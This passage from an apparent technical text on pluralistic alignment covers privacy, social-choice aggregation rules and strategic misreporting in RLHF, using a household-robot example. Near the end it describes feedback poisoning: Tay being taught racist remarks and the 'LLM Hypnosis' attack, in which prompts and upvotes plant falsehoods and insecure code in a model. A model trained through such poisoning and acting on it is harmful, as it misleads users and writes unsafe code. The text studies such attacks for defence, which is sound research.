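User-level privacy treats everything one person contributed as a single record. Randomised response can provide it by dividing ε among a user's m answers, but the errors then grow so fast that more answers make things worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of this approach grows in proportion to √m. With 1,000 users and a total ε of 1 for each, the numbers are:

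| Answers per user | True answers kept | Equivalent exact answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 214 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 25 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 2.5 |

A trusted server can do better. With n users who give m answers each, the lower bound on the error of any method is proportional to

d/√(nm) + √d / (√m · n · ε)

so further answers from each person can in principle help. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose averages the gradient over each user's answers, removes outliers, and adds noise that depends on how closely the users' averages agree. The upper bound on its error is d√d / (√m · n · ε), which also falls as m grows, but it is still d times the privacy term in the lower bound.

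The analysis assumes that all users share one reward function. When they don't, their average gradients differ no matter how many answers they give, and users who look like outliers may just have unusual preferences. A privacy method of this kind could remove feedback from the minority whose preferences the developer was trying to learn.

Noise makes it especially hard to measure how answers are related. To find out whether disagreement is stable, a developer compares two answers from the same person. If the device randomises both, the covariance between them is multiplied by (2α − 1)². With ε = 1 for each answer, the developer needs about 22 times as many pairs. With a total of ε = 1 for the person, the developer needs about 280 times as many. That would raise the 15,000 pairs in Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee to about 4 million.

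Comparing the answers on the device avoids the need for most of these extra people. The device checks whether its user gave the same answer twice, randomises that yes or no with ε = 1, and sends only the result. To estimate how often users agree with themselves, the developer then needs about 4.7 times as many people as it would without randomisation. Other people can supply the single answers needed to estimate how often two users agree.

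### What can stay on the device

Reward-free exploration doesn't require anyone to share judgements. Once the shared features are fixed, Eva's robot can also fit her weights to her exact answers without sending either anywhere. FedVPA-GP offers some evidence that this works for new users. It estimated z for simulated users who had taken no part in training, without changing the shared model, and its win rates for them were only two to three percentage points lower than for those who had taken part.

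If everything a server receives about a user is subject to ε = 1, privacy also limits how well the server can personalise, though not how well the user's own device can. Suppose 90% of users prefer answer A and 10% prefer B, so the odds are 9 to 1 that a new user prefers A. The signals from one user can shift those odds by a factor of at most 2.7, which leaves A more than three times as likely as B, so the server should give everyone A, whatever their devices report. A signal could justify B only if ε were above 2.2.

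If the language model is too large for the device, the server could generate several answers and the device could pick one using the user's weights. Cho and Sun pick answers from an unmodified model in this way, but with one reward model for everyone. The server would still receive the prompt, and the user's next message might reveal something about their preferences.

Only the features have to be learned from several people's data. Ana's choices can show how she trades cleanliness against quiet, but a model trained only on her data could treat that trade-off as a single quality. Data from people who make the trade-off differently would show that there are two qualities. A developer could pay consenting annotators for linked judgements, learn the features from those, and send the features to users' devices. But if none of the annotators reacts to cleaning products, the features may not distinguish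 one product from another, and a user with an allergy can't correct that by adjusting the weights.

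## Combining different rewards into one policy

The household robot needs one policy for all three residents, because Ben hears the vacuum no matter who asked for it. Shirali and colleagues give two more cases. A chatbot may not know which type of user it is serving, and a developer may want the same behaviour for everyone on matters such as truth and safety. In all three cases, the developer needs an aggregation rule.

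### Four rules and one table

The first kitchen example scored vacuuming tonight only relative to waiting until noon, but some rules also depend on how well off each person is. The table below keeps each person's difference in reward between those two options, but measures rewards relative to leaving the floor uncleaned, which is worth 0 to everyone. It also adds the option of sweeping, which is quiet but less thorough.

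| | Vacuum now | Sweep now | Wait until noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

Maximising the average reward, the utilitarian rule, means waiting until noon.

The max-min rule, also called egalitarian, maximises the reward of the worst-off person. If the robot has to do the same thing every day, this rule picks the sweep. But the robot can do better by tossing a coin each evening between vacuuming and waiting, which gives Ana and Ben an expected reward of 3 and Chloe 3.5. No policy gives the worst-off person more than 3, because Ben's reward plus twice Ana's is never above 9. The coin equalises only expected rewards, so Ben still gets 1 on half of the evenings.

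Nash welfare is the product of everyone's rewards. A 10% gain for one person counts as much as a 10% gain for another, so the rule favours people who have little while still counting everyone's gains. In the kitchen example, the policy that maximises Nash welfare is to vacuum on 31% of evenings.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced, shares only the mathematician's name with Nash welfare. It looks for a policy that people prefer at least half the time to any other policy:

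maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

If the residents choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they pick vacuuming over waiting in 54% of comparisons and over sweeping in 61%. The robot therefore vacuums every evening.

| Rule | Evenings with vacuuming | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Nash welfare | 31% | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.23 |
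| Max-min | 50% | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.17 |
| Nash learning | 100% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.00 |

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, place the rules based on rewards in one family. If v_m is what a policy gives to person m out of M, the family is

W_α = [ (v₁^α + … + v_M^α) / M ]^(1/α)

Setting α to 1 makes W_α the average reward. As α approaches 0, W_α approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies by Nash welfare, and as α goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest reward. A developer can therefore choose how much extra weight to give people with low rewards, instead of picking one of three fixed rules.

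### When the average is an ordinary learning problem

For tasks with several steps, the average has a practical advantage. If users share the transition rule and differ only in their rewards, then

average over u of E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r_u(s_t, a_t) ] = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r̄(s_t, a_t) ]

where r̄ is the average of the users' reward functions. This holds because a policy leads to the same states and actions with the same probabilities, whoever is judging them. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, point out that the task is then a standard one, so the developer can average the rewards and use any reinforcement learning algorithm. It also means that some policy without any randomness is among the best.

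Max-min doesn't reduce to a single reward function in this way. If we give Ana a weight of ⅔ and Ben ⅓, vacuuming and waiting both score 3, so the coin toss is optimal for this combined reward. But vacuuming every evening is also optimal, so maximizing the combined reward doesn't guarantee that the robot will mix.

The reduction also fails if the transition rules differ. Suppose the charger is to the left of the robot's starting point in half of the homes and to the right in the others. A wrong turn leaves the robot where it was, and each step at the charger earns 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always turns left earns 9 in half of the homes and nothing in the rest, an average of 4.5. Choosing a direction at random at each step averages 8.18, and trying left once and then right averages 8.55. Labbi and colleagues prove that when transition rules differ, a random policy can beat every deterministic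 one, and a policy with memory can do better still.

### Comparing one person's points with another's

People's choices don't reveal where their zero lies, and a large reward gap looks the same as a smaller gap with higher consistency. Two developers could therefore study Ben's choices and infer rewards that differ by a constant or by a factor. The table shows how often the robot would vacuum under each rule:

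| Change to Ben's rewards | Average | Nash welfare | Max-min | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31% | 50% | 100% |
| Add 2 to each | 0% | 63% | 83% | 100% |
| Halve each | 100% | 31% | 12.5% | 100% |

Averaging rewards requires a common unit across people, but not a common zero. Nash welfare allows different units as long as each person's reward has a meaningful zero. Max-min requires both a common unit and meaningful zeros. Nash learning requires neither because it uses only people's choices, which are the same in every row.

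Rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range doesn't solve the problem. If we set each resident's best option to 1 and worst to 0, maximizing the average selects vacuuming instead of noon, because Ben's strong preference now counts no more than Chloe's mild one. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to everyone's rewards to keep them positive, and acknowledge that a different constant can change which policy wins. If we add 10 to every reward in the kitchen, maximizing Nash welfare selects noon every time, as maximizing the original average does.

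Shirali and colleagues turn the missing zeros into an argument for the average. They ask that a rule rank the answers in the same way for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. They then prove, under mild conditions, that a rule which scores each answer from users' rewards for that answer must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

f(r₁, …, r_K) = w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K + constant

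Adding 2 to all of Ben's rewards raises every score in a weighted sum by the same amount, so the ranking can't change. With max-min, the same addition can change who is worst off, and so change the ranking. The theorem therefore rules out max-min and Nash welfare. Among weighted sums, Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights because unequal weights would count some people more than others.

The argument depends on people being equally consistent in their choices. If they aren't, their choices don't give their rewards a common unit either, and the average fails the same test, as the row with Ben's rewards halved shows.

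Max-min can also avoid the theorem if the developer measures each person's gain over a fixed alternative, such as leaving the floor dirty or giving the reference policy's usual answer. Comparisons do reveal these gains. An answer's score then depends on people's rewards for the alternative as well as for the answer, so the theorem doesn't cover it, just as it doesn't cover the Borda count. The developer still has to justify the choice of alternative and assume that different people's gains share a common unit.

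The theorem is about what can be learned from users' choices, not about what is fair. Someone who thinks the worst-off user should come first could reasonably respond by collecting better data, for example by asking users which answers they find unacceptable.

### Training for the worst-off group

The moral case for max-min is that an average allows many small gains to outweigh one serious loss. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the rule to groups of users. They first prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one pooled reward falls short of the best policy for a given group. For a group with distinctive preferences, the bound rises as its share of the population falls. Their method then works as follows:

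1. It clusters the annotators by their choices and fits a reward model to each group.
2. It finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy.
3. It updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and returns to step 2.

In a small test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training GPT-2 on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short.

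A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of user groups simulated by GPT-4. Each cell shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, first by one group's standards and then by the other's:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56% / 52% | 54% / 54% | 56% / 53% |
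| One reward model, ten to one | 55% / 45% | 54% / 46% | 56% / 45% |
| Max-min | 58% / 60% | 55% / 56% | 58% / 56% |

Max-min did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than the model trained on unequal groups. But max-min's reward models were trained on data with equal groups, so the first row is the fairer comparison, and the gains there are 1 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each figure could be off by about 14 points.

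The majority groups didn't lose anything either. This suggests that the groups' wishes were largely compatible, since one review can be both positive and short. The experiments therefore don't show how max-min performs when helping one group hurts another, as it does in the kitchen.

The rule can also give one person complete control. Suppose a fourth resident dislikes the robot and assigns a reward of 0.2 to vacuuming and 0.1 to each of the other two options. This person is the worst off whatever the robot does, so max-min makes it vacuum every evening. That raises the fourth resident's reward by only 0.1, while Ben's expected reward falls from 3 to 1. Applying the rule to large groups instead of individuals reduces this risk, but it also hides people who are badly served within their group.

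### Circular majorities and Arrow's theorem

Nash learning avoids comparing people's reward scales, but majority preferences can form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three equally common types of people each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. One type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each of these preferences wins two thirds of the comparisons, so every answer loses to some other answer.

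Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. If the first type shrinks to 32% of the population and the others grow to 34% each, their probabilities become 34%, 34% and 32%. By contrast, a policy that maximises the pooled reward would always give answer 1, and would switch entirely to answer 2 if the first type became slightly more common than the others. Voting theorists call the rule behind Nash learning maximal lotteries.

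Nash learning trains a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts which one people prefer. Unlike a single score for each answer, this model can represent cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its predictions also don't depend on which other answers are in the data. But Nash learning randomises only when no option beats all the others. When one does, as in the kitchen example, it always chooses the option the majority prefers.

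Arrow's theorem shows that circles are part of a wider problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
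- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting doesn't always produce a consistent ranking, because one majority can prefer answer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Under the Borda count, the order of two answers can depend on how people rank a third. The same can happen when a developer pools comparisons from different people, because pooling can rank answers by their Borda count.

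Arrow's impossibility theorem applies only to rules that take rankings and return a ranking. It does not cover averaging rewards, which uses the strength of people's preferences, or maximal lotteries, which return probabilities over the options. But using preference strength helps only if it can be compared between people. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains if the zero and unit of each person's reward scale are arbitrary.

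The first condition can also be stricter than necessary. If each person has an ideal summary length and likes a summary less the further it is from that length, majority preferences can't form a cycle. Developers can therefore still aggregate preferences despite Arrow's theorem, but they have to relax a condition, restrict the kinds of preference they expect, or collect information that rankings lack.

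### How much average reward a method can lose

Even a developer who has settled on the average can't calculate it from anonymous comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how costly this is. Users have utilities between 0 and 1 and prefer x to y with probability σ( β · (u(x) − u(y)) ). In this formula β is the users' consistency, and not the price of the KL penalty. A method's distortion is the worst case, over all populations, of

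best achievable average utility / average utility of the method's policy

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and about 5 at β = 10. People who choose more consistently are harder to serve because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

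The proof uses a case with one valuable answer among many ordinary ones. At β = 5, suppose just under 20% of users value a special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other users value the special answer at 0 and each ordinary answer at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each ordinary answer 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. But users' choices split 50/50 on every pair of answers, so no method can find the special one except by luck.

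Nash learning matches the lower bound exactly, with or without a limit on KL divergence. For any two policies, the win rate satisfies

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ β · ( L · average utility of π − ℓ · average utility of π′ )

where L is ¼ and ℓ is (σ(β) − ½)/β. The policy from Nash learning wins at least half the time against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least 0, so the best average can be at most L/ℓ times the average under Nash learning, and L/ℓ is the lower bound above.

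The standard method has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of this bound, or 6.4 at β = 5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with β. Suppose the comparisons come mostly from a strong model whose answer c is excellent, but the model in training almost never writes c and the KL limit keeps it that way. It can choose only between a and b. At β = 5, the utilities might be:

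| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Against c, b wins 3.1% of the time and a wins 3.0%. If c is several hundred times as common in the comparisons as a or b, these results determine the scores, and b ranks above a. The policy then moves to b, although a is nearly eight times as good on average. At β = 10, the same construction makes a over 600 times as good as b.

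This example works only if the compared answers are very different from those the policy can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, although they know it can be at least about β for large β. A developer can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of answers that the model being trained produces.

The worst case is a poor guide to how much a method usually loses. In the kitchen, the highest reward is 5, so dividing all rewards by 5 gives utilities between 0 and 1 and β = 5. The guarantee for Nash learning allows a ratio of 2.5, but the actual ratio is 3.33/3, or 1.11. A pooled reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would also choose vacuuming and lose no more. On most of the Pew survey questions, the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking. An and Du (2026) note in *Open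 Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that guarantees from voting theory typically cover the worst case and ignore which preferences are common in real data.

The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example of the special answer wouldn't change anyone's choices, but it would reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.2. Distortion is best used to test which methods can fail badly, and Nash learning is safer by that test. A lower distortion doesn't mean that switching to Nash learning would make users happier on average, and it doesn't protect people like Ben.

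### Several reward functions instead of one

A developer can also keep the disagreement in the trained system. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions, called an ensemble, whose disagreements match those of the annotators. If 70% of annotators prefer y to y′, reward functions with about 70% of the total weight should do so too:

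share of annotators who prefer y ≈ Σ_j w_j · 1[ r_j(y) > r_j(y′) ]

The last factor is 1 if reward function j prefers y and 0 otherwise. This method needs several annotators for each pair but no record of who they were.

The ensemble can be small even if the population is large. If we could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators would keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares.

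In practice, the method builds the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns to predict the vote shares, and each later one learns to predict the remaining error. After each addition, the method recalculates all the weights. On four datasets, two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward function that puts one answer firmly ahead of the other. Gains tapered off at around six models.

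A single firm ranking is a rather easy benchmark to beat. On a 70/30 split, its squared error is always at least 0.09, while two reward functions can reduce the error to 0. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70% share for a pair. The advantage of the ensemble is that each reward function represents one consistent view and can be used to train its own policy.

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use these policies. The system can show an answer from each policy or merge those answers into one, pick the policy that best matches the user's stated preferences, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. Random choice represents the population fairly over many requests but, as in the 51/49 example, often gives individual users the wrong answer.

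An ensemble can match people's votes on every pair of options and still get their favourites wrong because, as with the summary lengths, very different populations can produce the same pairwise votes. If residents split 50/50 on every pair of three cleaning times, the middle time might be nobody's favourite or the favourite of a third of them.

Some reward functions in an ensemble could also be extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that calibration suffers only limited damage if you remove the ones that disagree with annotators unusually often, but the bound is loose. If the typical error is 10 percentage points and even the best reward function disagrees with 20% of judgements, the theorem still allows such outliers to make up more than half of the ensemble. They also caution that on highly contested topics a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reproducing the spread of opinion.

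### Several answers to choose from

If the agent can offer several answers, users can settle the matter themselves. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that writes k answers and lets the user pick. They measure how often a random user finds at least one of them as good as a rival's single answer. The best rate that any method can guarantee for every population is

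k / (k + 1)

One answer guarantees 50%, two guarantee 67% and nine guarantee 90%. No method can guarantee more, because the rival's answer might be as likely to be the user's favourite as each of the method's answers.

Asking a model trained with Nash learning for more answers may not help. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the model gives the majority's answer on every attempt. If a policy gives each answer half the time, each user has a 75% chance of seeing their preferred answer at least once in two independent attempts, and a 94% chance in four.

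To reach the guaranteed rate, Cai and Zheng train the policy in a game with k + 1 players, each of whom writes one answer and wins if the user likes it best. When all players use the same policy, each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no player can win more often by switching policies, so an answer from any other policy beats k answers from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The developer has to choose k before training, because the game rewards more variety when there are more players.

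The guarantee assumes that users read all the answers and recognise the best one, although a small model that predicts the user's choice could do this for them. Covering small groups also takes many answers, because under the guarantee an answer can appear only if more than 1/(k + 1) of users like it best. For example, covering the favourite of a 2% minority takes about 50 answers.

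## When users misreport to steer the agent

The aggregation rules above treat people's feedback as truthful. But someone who knows how the agent combines feedback can sometimes get a better result by misreporting what they want. Because these misreports are deliberate, asking the same question again won't expose them the way it can expose careless answers.

### How exaggeration pays

A kitchen robot that maximises average reward waits until noon to vacuum, because the residents' rewards for waiting add up to 10, against 9 for vacuuming now. If Ana claims that vacuuming now is worth 6 to her, when it is really worth 4, the reported total for vacuuming rises to 11 and the robot vacuums. Ana's true reward rises from 2 to 4, while Ben's drops from 5 to 1.

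Ana can exaggerate her preference without stating any numbers. Her true reward gap between the two options is 2, so under the Bradley-Terry model she would pick vacuuming 88% of the time. If she picks it more than 95% of the time, the gap looks larger than 3, which is enough to change the robot's decision.

The other residents can exaggerate too. If all three, scoring on a scale from 0 to 10, give 10 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, vacuuming wins by 20 to 10. Averaging the scores then amounts to a majority vote, and the robot no longer learns how strongly anyone feels.

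People can also lie about things they don't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, recast here as a choice between two cleaning plans. Plan A scores 0.5 for cleanliness and 0.5 for quiet, and plan B scores 0.75 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet. One person cares only about cleanliness and the other only about quiet, so plan A has the higher total. If the first person pretends to dislike quiet as much as they like cleanliness, plan B wins and their reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar example works against max-min, because the lie makes the first person look badly off under plan A. In the worst case, one person's lie can reduce the average reward from nearly the maximum possible to almost nothing.

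With pooled comparisons, it can pay to rank a rival last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have a reason to misreport because the reward model follows the Borda count. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to A and A to C. The table shows each answer's Borda count:

| | Everyone is honest | Minority ranks A last | Both groups rank their rival last |
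|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The minority gets its favourite, B, by pretending that A is worse than C. If the majority responds by pretending that B is worse than C, A wins again, but C now scores higher than B, although everyone prefers B to C.

Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before training. Doing so would defeat this particular lie, because A still wins both of its pairwise votes. An and Du suggest rules that always choose an option that wins all its pairwise votes as one way to make manipulation harder.

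### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no reasonable rule can rule out manipulation altogether. His theorem applies when

- at least three outcomes are possible;
- people may rank the outcomes in any order;
- the rule picks one outcome without using chance;
- people care only about the outcome, and their reports have no other consequences for them.

Under these conditions, either one person always decides the outcome, or in some situation someone's best report depends on what the others do. In the second case, if the rule asks people for their preferences, someone can gain by lying. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule can prevent people from gaining by lying only if it picks at random among rules that each either leave the choice to one person or allow only two outcomes.

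Gibbard's theorem, unlike Arrow's, covers averaging rewards, because it applies to anything people do to influence the outcome, including rating answers and giving demonstrations. It shows that in some situation a person can benefit from misreporting, but not how often such situations arise. A developer can avoid this result only by giving up one of the theorem's conditions.

### Demonstrations that are costly to fake

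In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose reward function it doesn't know. They share the goal of the person doing well, so the person benefits from teaching the robot honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people. The robot maximises the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares about their own, so teaching honestly may no longer be a person's best strategy.

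For example, a common way to learn from demonstrations matches the robot's behaviour to the average demonstration. If Ana wants it to clean for 30 minutes and Ben wants 10, honest demonstrations lead to 20. If Ana demonstrates 50 minutes instead, the robot cleans for 30. With N people, the best lie is N times what you want minus the sum of the others' demonstrations. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly find the best lie even in tasks with several steps.

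The researchers' remedy is to make lying costly. Each person first operates the robot for T rounds and receives the reward from whatever they choose. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards, and then acts once for everyone. A person's payoff is

rewards from their own T choices + reward from the robot's action

Suppose two residents like vacuuming best, two like waiting until noon, and Eva likes sweeping. Eva's rewards are 3 for sweeping, 2 for noon and 0 for vacuuming. The robot takes each person's most frequent choice as their favourite and adopts the most common favourite, tossing a coin to break ties. If Eva is honest, vacuuming and noon tie, which gives her an expected reward of 1. If she pretends to prefer noon, noon wins and she gets 2. But she gives up 1 point each time she demonstrates noon instead of sweeping. With one demonstration, this loss cancels her gain of 1. With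 three, she has to choose noon at least twice for the robot to take it as her favourite, so she loses at least 2 points to gain 1.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy under this kind of rule if the number of rounds, T, exceeds 2C/ε, where C is an upper limit on anyone's reward and ε is the smallest gap between a person's best option and their next best. People who are nearly indifferent between their top two options lose little by lying, so the guarantee requires many more rounds for them.

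The theorem also assumes that the robot acts only once after the demonstrations. If it acted on 30 evenings, pretending would gain Eva 30 points, and it would take about 60 rounds of demonstrations to make honesty the better choice for her. People therefore have a strong reason to mislead a robot that learns for a week and then works for years.

People have less reason to misreport when their demonstrations have even modest consequences for them. In a vote with three people and three options, a third of all possible reward functions give someone a reason to lie in some situation. According to Fickinger and colleagues, the share falls to a ninth if the demonstration matters as much to the person as the robot's action does.

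Even honest demonstrations may show only people's favourite actions. If two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), neither will demonstrate the second action, although it has the highest total value. A proposed variant addresses this by having the robot carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it, which encourages them to work through the options in order of preference.

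### Making people pay for the harm they cause

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let annotators report a probability for each answer to show how much they favour it. In their example, one annotator favours the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, and everyone else favours the second by 80% to 20%. The rule for combining these reports takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. The lone annotator can raise this to the 60% they wanted by claiming to favour the first answer by 87% to 13%, however many people disagree. If nothing naturally discourages such lying, the developer can add a penalty for it.

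Their solution adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, in which each person pays for the harm that their report does to the others:

payment = best total the others could have had − total the others get

In the kitchen, honest reports lead the robot to wait until noon. Ana and Chloe together get 5 points from this but would have got 8 from vacuuming, so Ben pays the 3-point difference. He is still better off, because waiting is worth 4 points more to him than vacuuming. If Ana exaggerated to make the robot vacuum, Ben and Chloe would get 5 instead of 8. Ana would pay 3 points for a gain of 2, so she is better off telling the truth.

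Reporting honestly is best for each person because their payoff after the payment is everyone's total reward minus an amount they can't influence. They therefore want the robot to maximise the true total.

The mechanism assumes that everyone's rewards and payments are measured in the same unit. This is a strong assumption when people differ in wealth, because 3 euros means less to a rich resident than to a poor one. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the payments as taxes or that an AI company could build them into annotators' pay. They prove that suitable payments exist for a family of aggregation rules, but their experiments don't test whether people respond to the payments.

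Payments also don't stop people from coordinating their lies. If Ana and Chloe both claim that vacuuming is worth 10 to them, the robot vacuums and neither pays anything, because either report alone would have been enough to make it vacuum.

### What truthfulness costs without payments

A method is strategyproof if honest reporting is always a person's best choice, whatever the others report. The main theorem of Kleine Buening and colleagues gives the price of this property. With k people and no payments, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most

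1/k of the best possible average reward

and collecting more data doesn't help. To see why, suppose that each of ten people has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and that a compromise is worth nearly 1 to everybody. Letting one person choose gives an average reward of about 0.1, while the compromise gives nearly 1. By Gibbard's theorem, the only other safe rules are limited to two outcomes, and a rule that fixes them in advance will often leave out the right compromise.

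Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem. They fit each person's weights separately, take the median weight for each feature, and choose a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. If three residents' weights for quiet are 0.5, 1 and 4, and the third resident exaggerates the 4 to 40, the median stays at 1 but the average rises from 1.8 to 13.8. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per person.

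The method assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently. This assumption fails in the kitchen example, because vacuuming makes both the floor cleaner and the evening noisier. When the assumption holds, the majority in effect decides each feature, so strong minority preferences count no more than weak ones.

The guarantee of a high average reward also requires the median weight to approach the average weight as more people take part. In Elm Court, the median reward gap between evening and noon is +0.62 but the average gap is −0.27, so the median favours the wrong time no matter how many residents take part.

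In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study an agent that repeatedly chooses between two answers. If people vote on each choice separately, and extra votes for an answer never make it less likely, nobody can gain by voting against what they want. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the model restricts preferences. Each choice contributes separately to a person's total reward, so what they want on one doesn't depend on the others.

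One such rule picks a person at random for each choice and does what they want. In the worst case, it loses almost all of the achievable benefit, because a majority with little at stake can outweigh a minority with much more at stake. The calculated loss was limited in all four datasets of real preferences examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Preferences were estimated from existing answers, so the results estimate the loss from using the rule but don't test whether it makes people more honest.

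Their analysis also shows that under ordinary pooled training, annotators do best by answering honestly if the agent faces the same mix of choices they did and their honest answers always match their preferences. If their honest answers are noisy, they can gain influence by answering more consistently than they really would, as Ana did.

This seems to conflict with the Borda example, where lying worked even though everyone chose consistently. The results differ because the agent uses the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it chooses between two given answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so ranking C above A makes it choose C more often, which the minority dislikes. In the Borda example, the agent always gives the top-scoring answer, which is never C. A small training penalty for drifting from the reference policy can therefore make this kind of lie more attractive.

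Another approach is to give more influence to people whose reports prove accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that this can make honest reporting the best strategy, with an average error per round that shrinks towards zero. But it works only if someone can later check the right answer, which is possible for reports of traffic jams but not for whether Ben really prefers quiet.

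### Evidence from practice

The clearest case of users steering an agent is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Fickinger and colleagues report that in less than 24 hours, a group of users taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. They suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. However, the users were pranksters rather than people trying to make the agent serve them better.

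*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. Because the model's answers vary, an attacker can prompt it until it produces the desired falsehood and then reward that answer. In the paper's experiments, the attack inserted false facts and fake financial news into the model and made it more likely to write insecure code. The paper shows that the attack is feasible, but not that anyone uses it.

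Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lie in screening questions to qualify for better-paid work. This shows that workers respond to incentives, but they lie to get paid, not to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues and Park and colleagues use hypothetical examples to illustrate steering, so it remains unclear how often annotators misreport their preferences to influence an agent.

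### What coordinated feedback would look like

Coordinated feedback should leave traces, such as unusually high agreement, if the developer records which account gave each judgement. Two honest people who share a favourite and each pick it 80% of the time will agree on 68% of comparisons. The chance that they agree on 50 in a row is about four in a billion, so accounts that do this deserve a closer look.

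Another sign is a ranking that doesn't fit a person's other choices. In the Borda example, the minority ranks C above A, although its other judgements suggest that it dislikes C's features. A developer could look for accounts whose choices a personalised reward model mispredicts mainly in comparisons involving one rival answer. Bursts of similar votes from new accounts would also be suspicious.

None of these signs proves that people are lying. People with strong preferences also answer consistently, and a group of disabled users might organise to report a real problem. As with inconsistent annotators, reviewing suspicious accounts by hand is safer than automatically deleting their feedback. Secure aggregation and randomised answers make all of these signs harder to see.

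### Whether the assumptions fit real people

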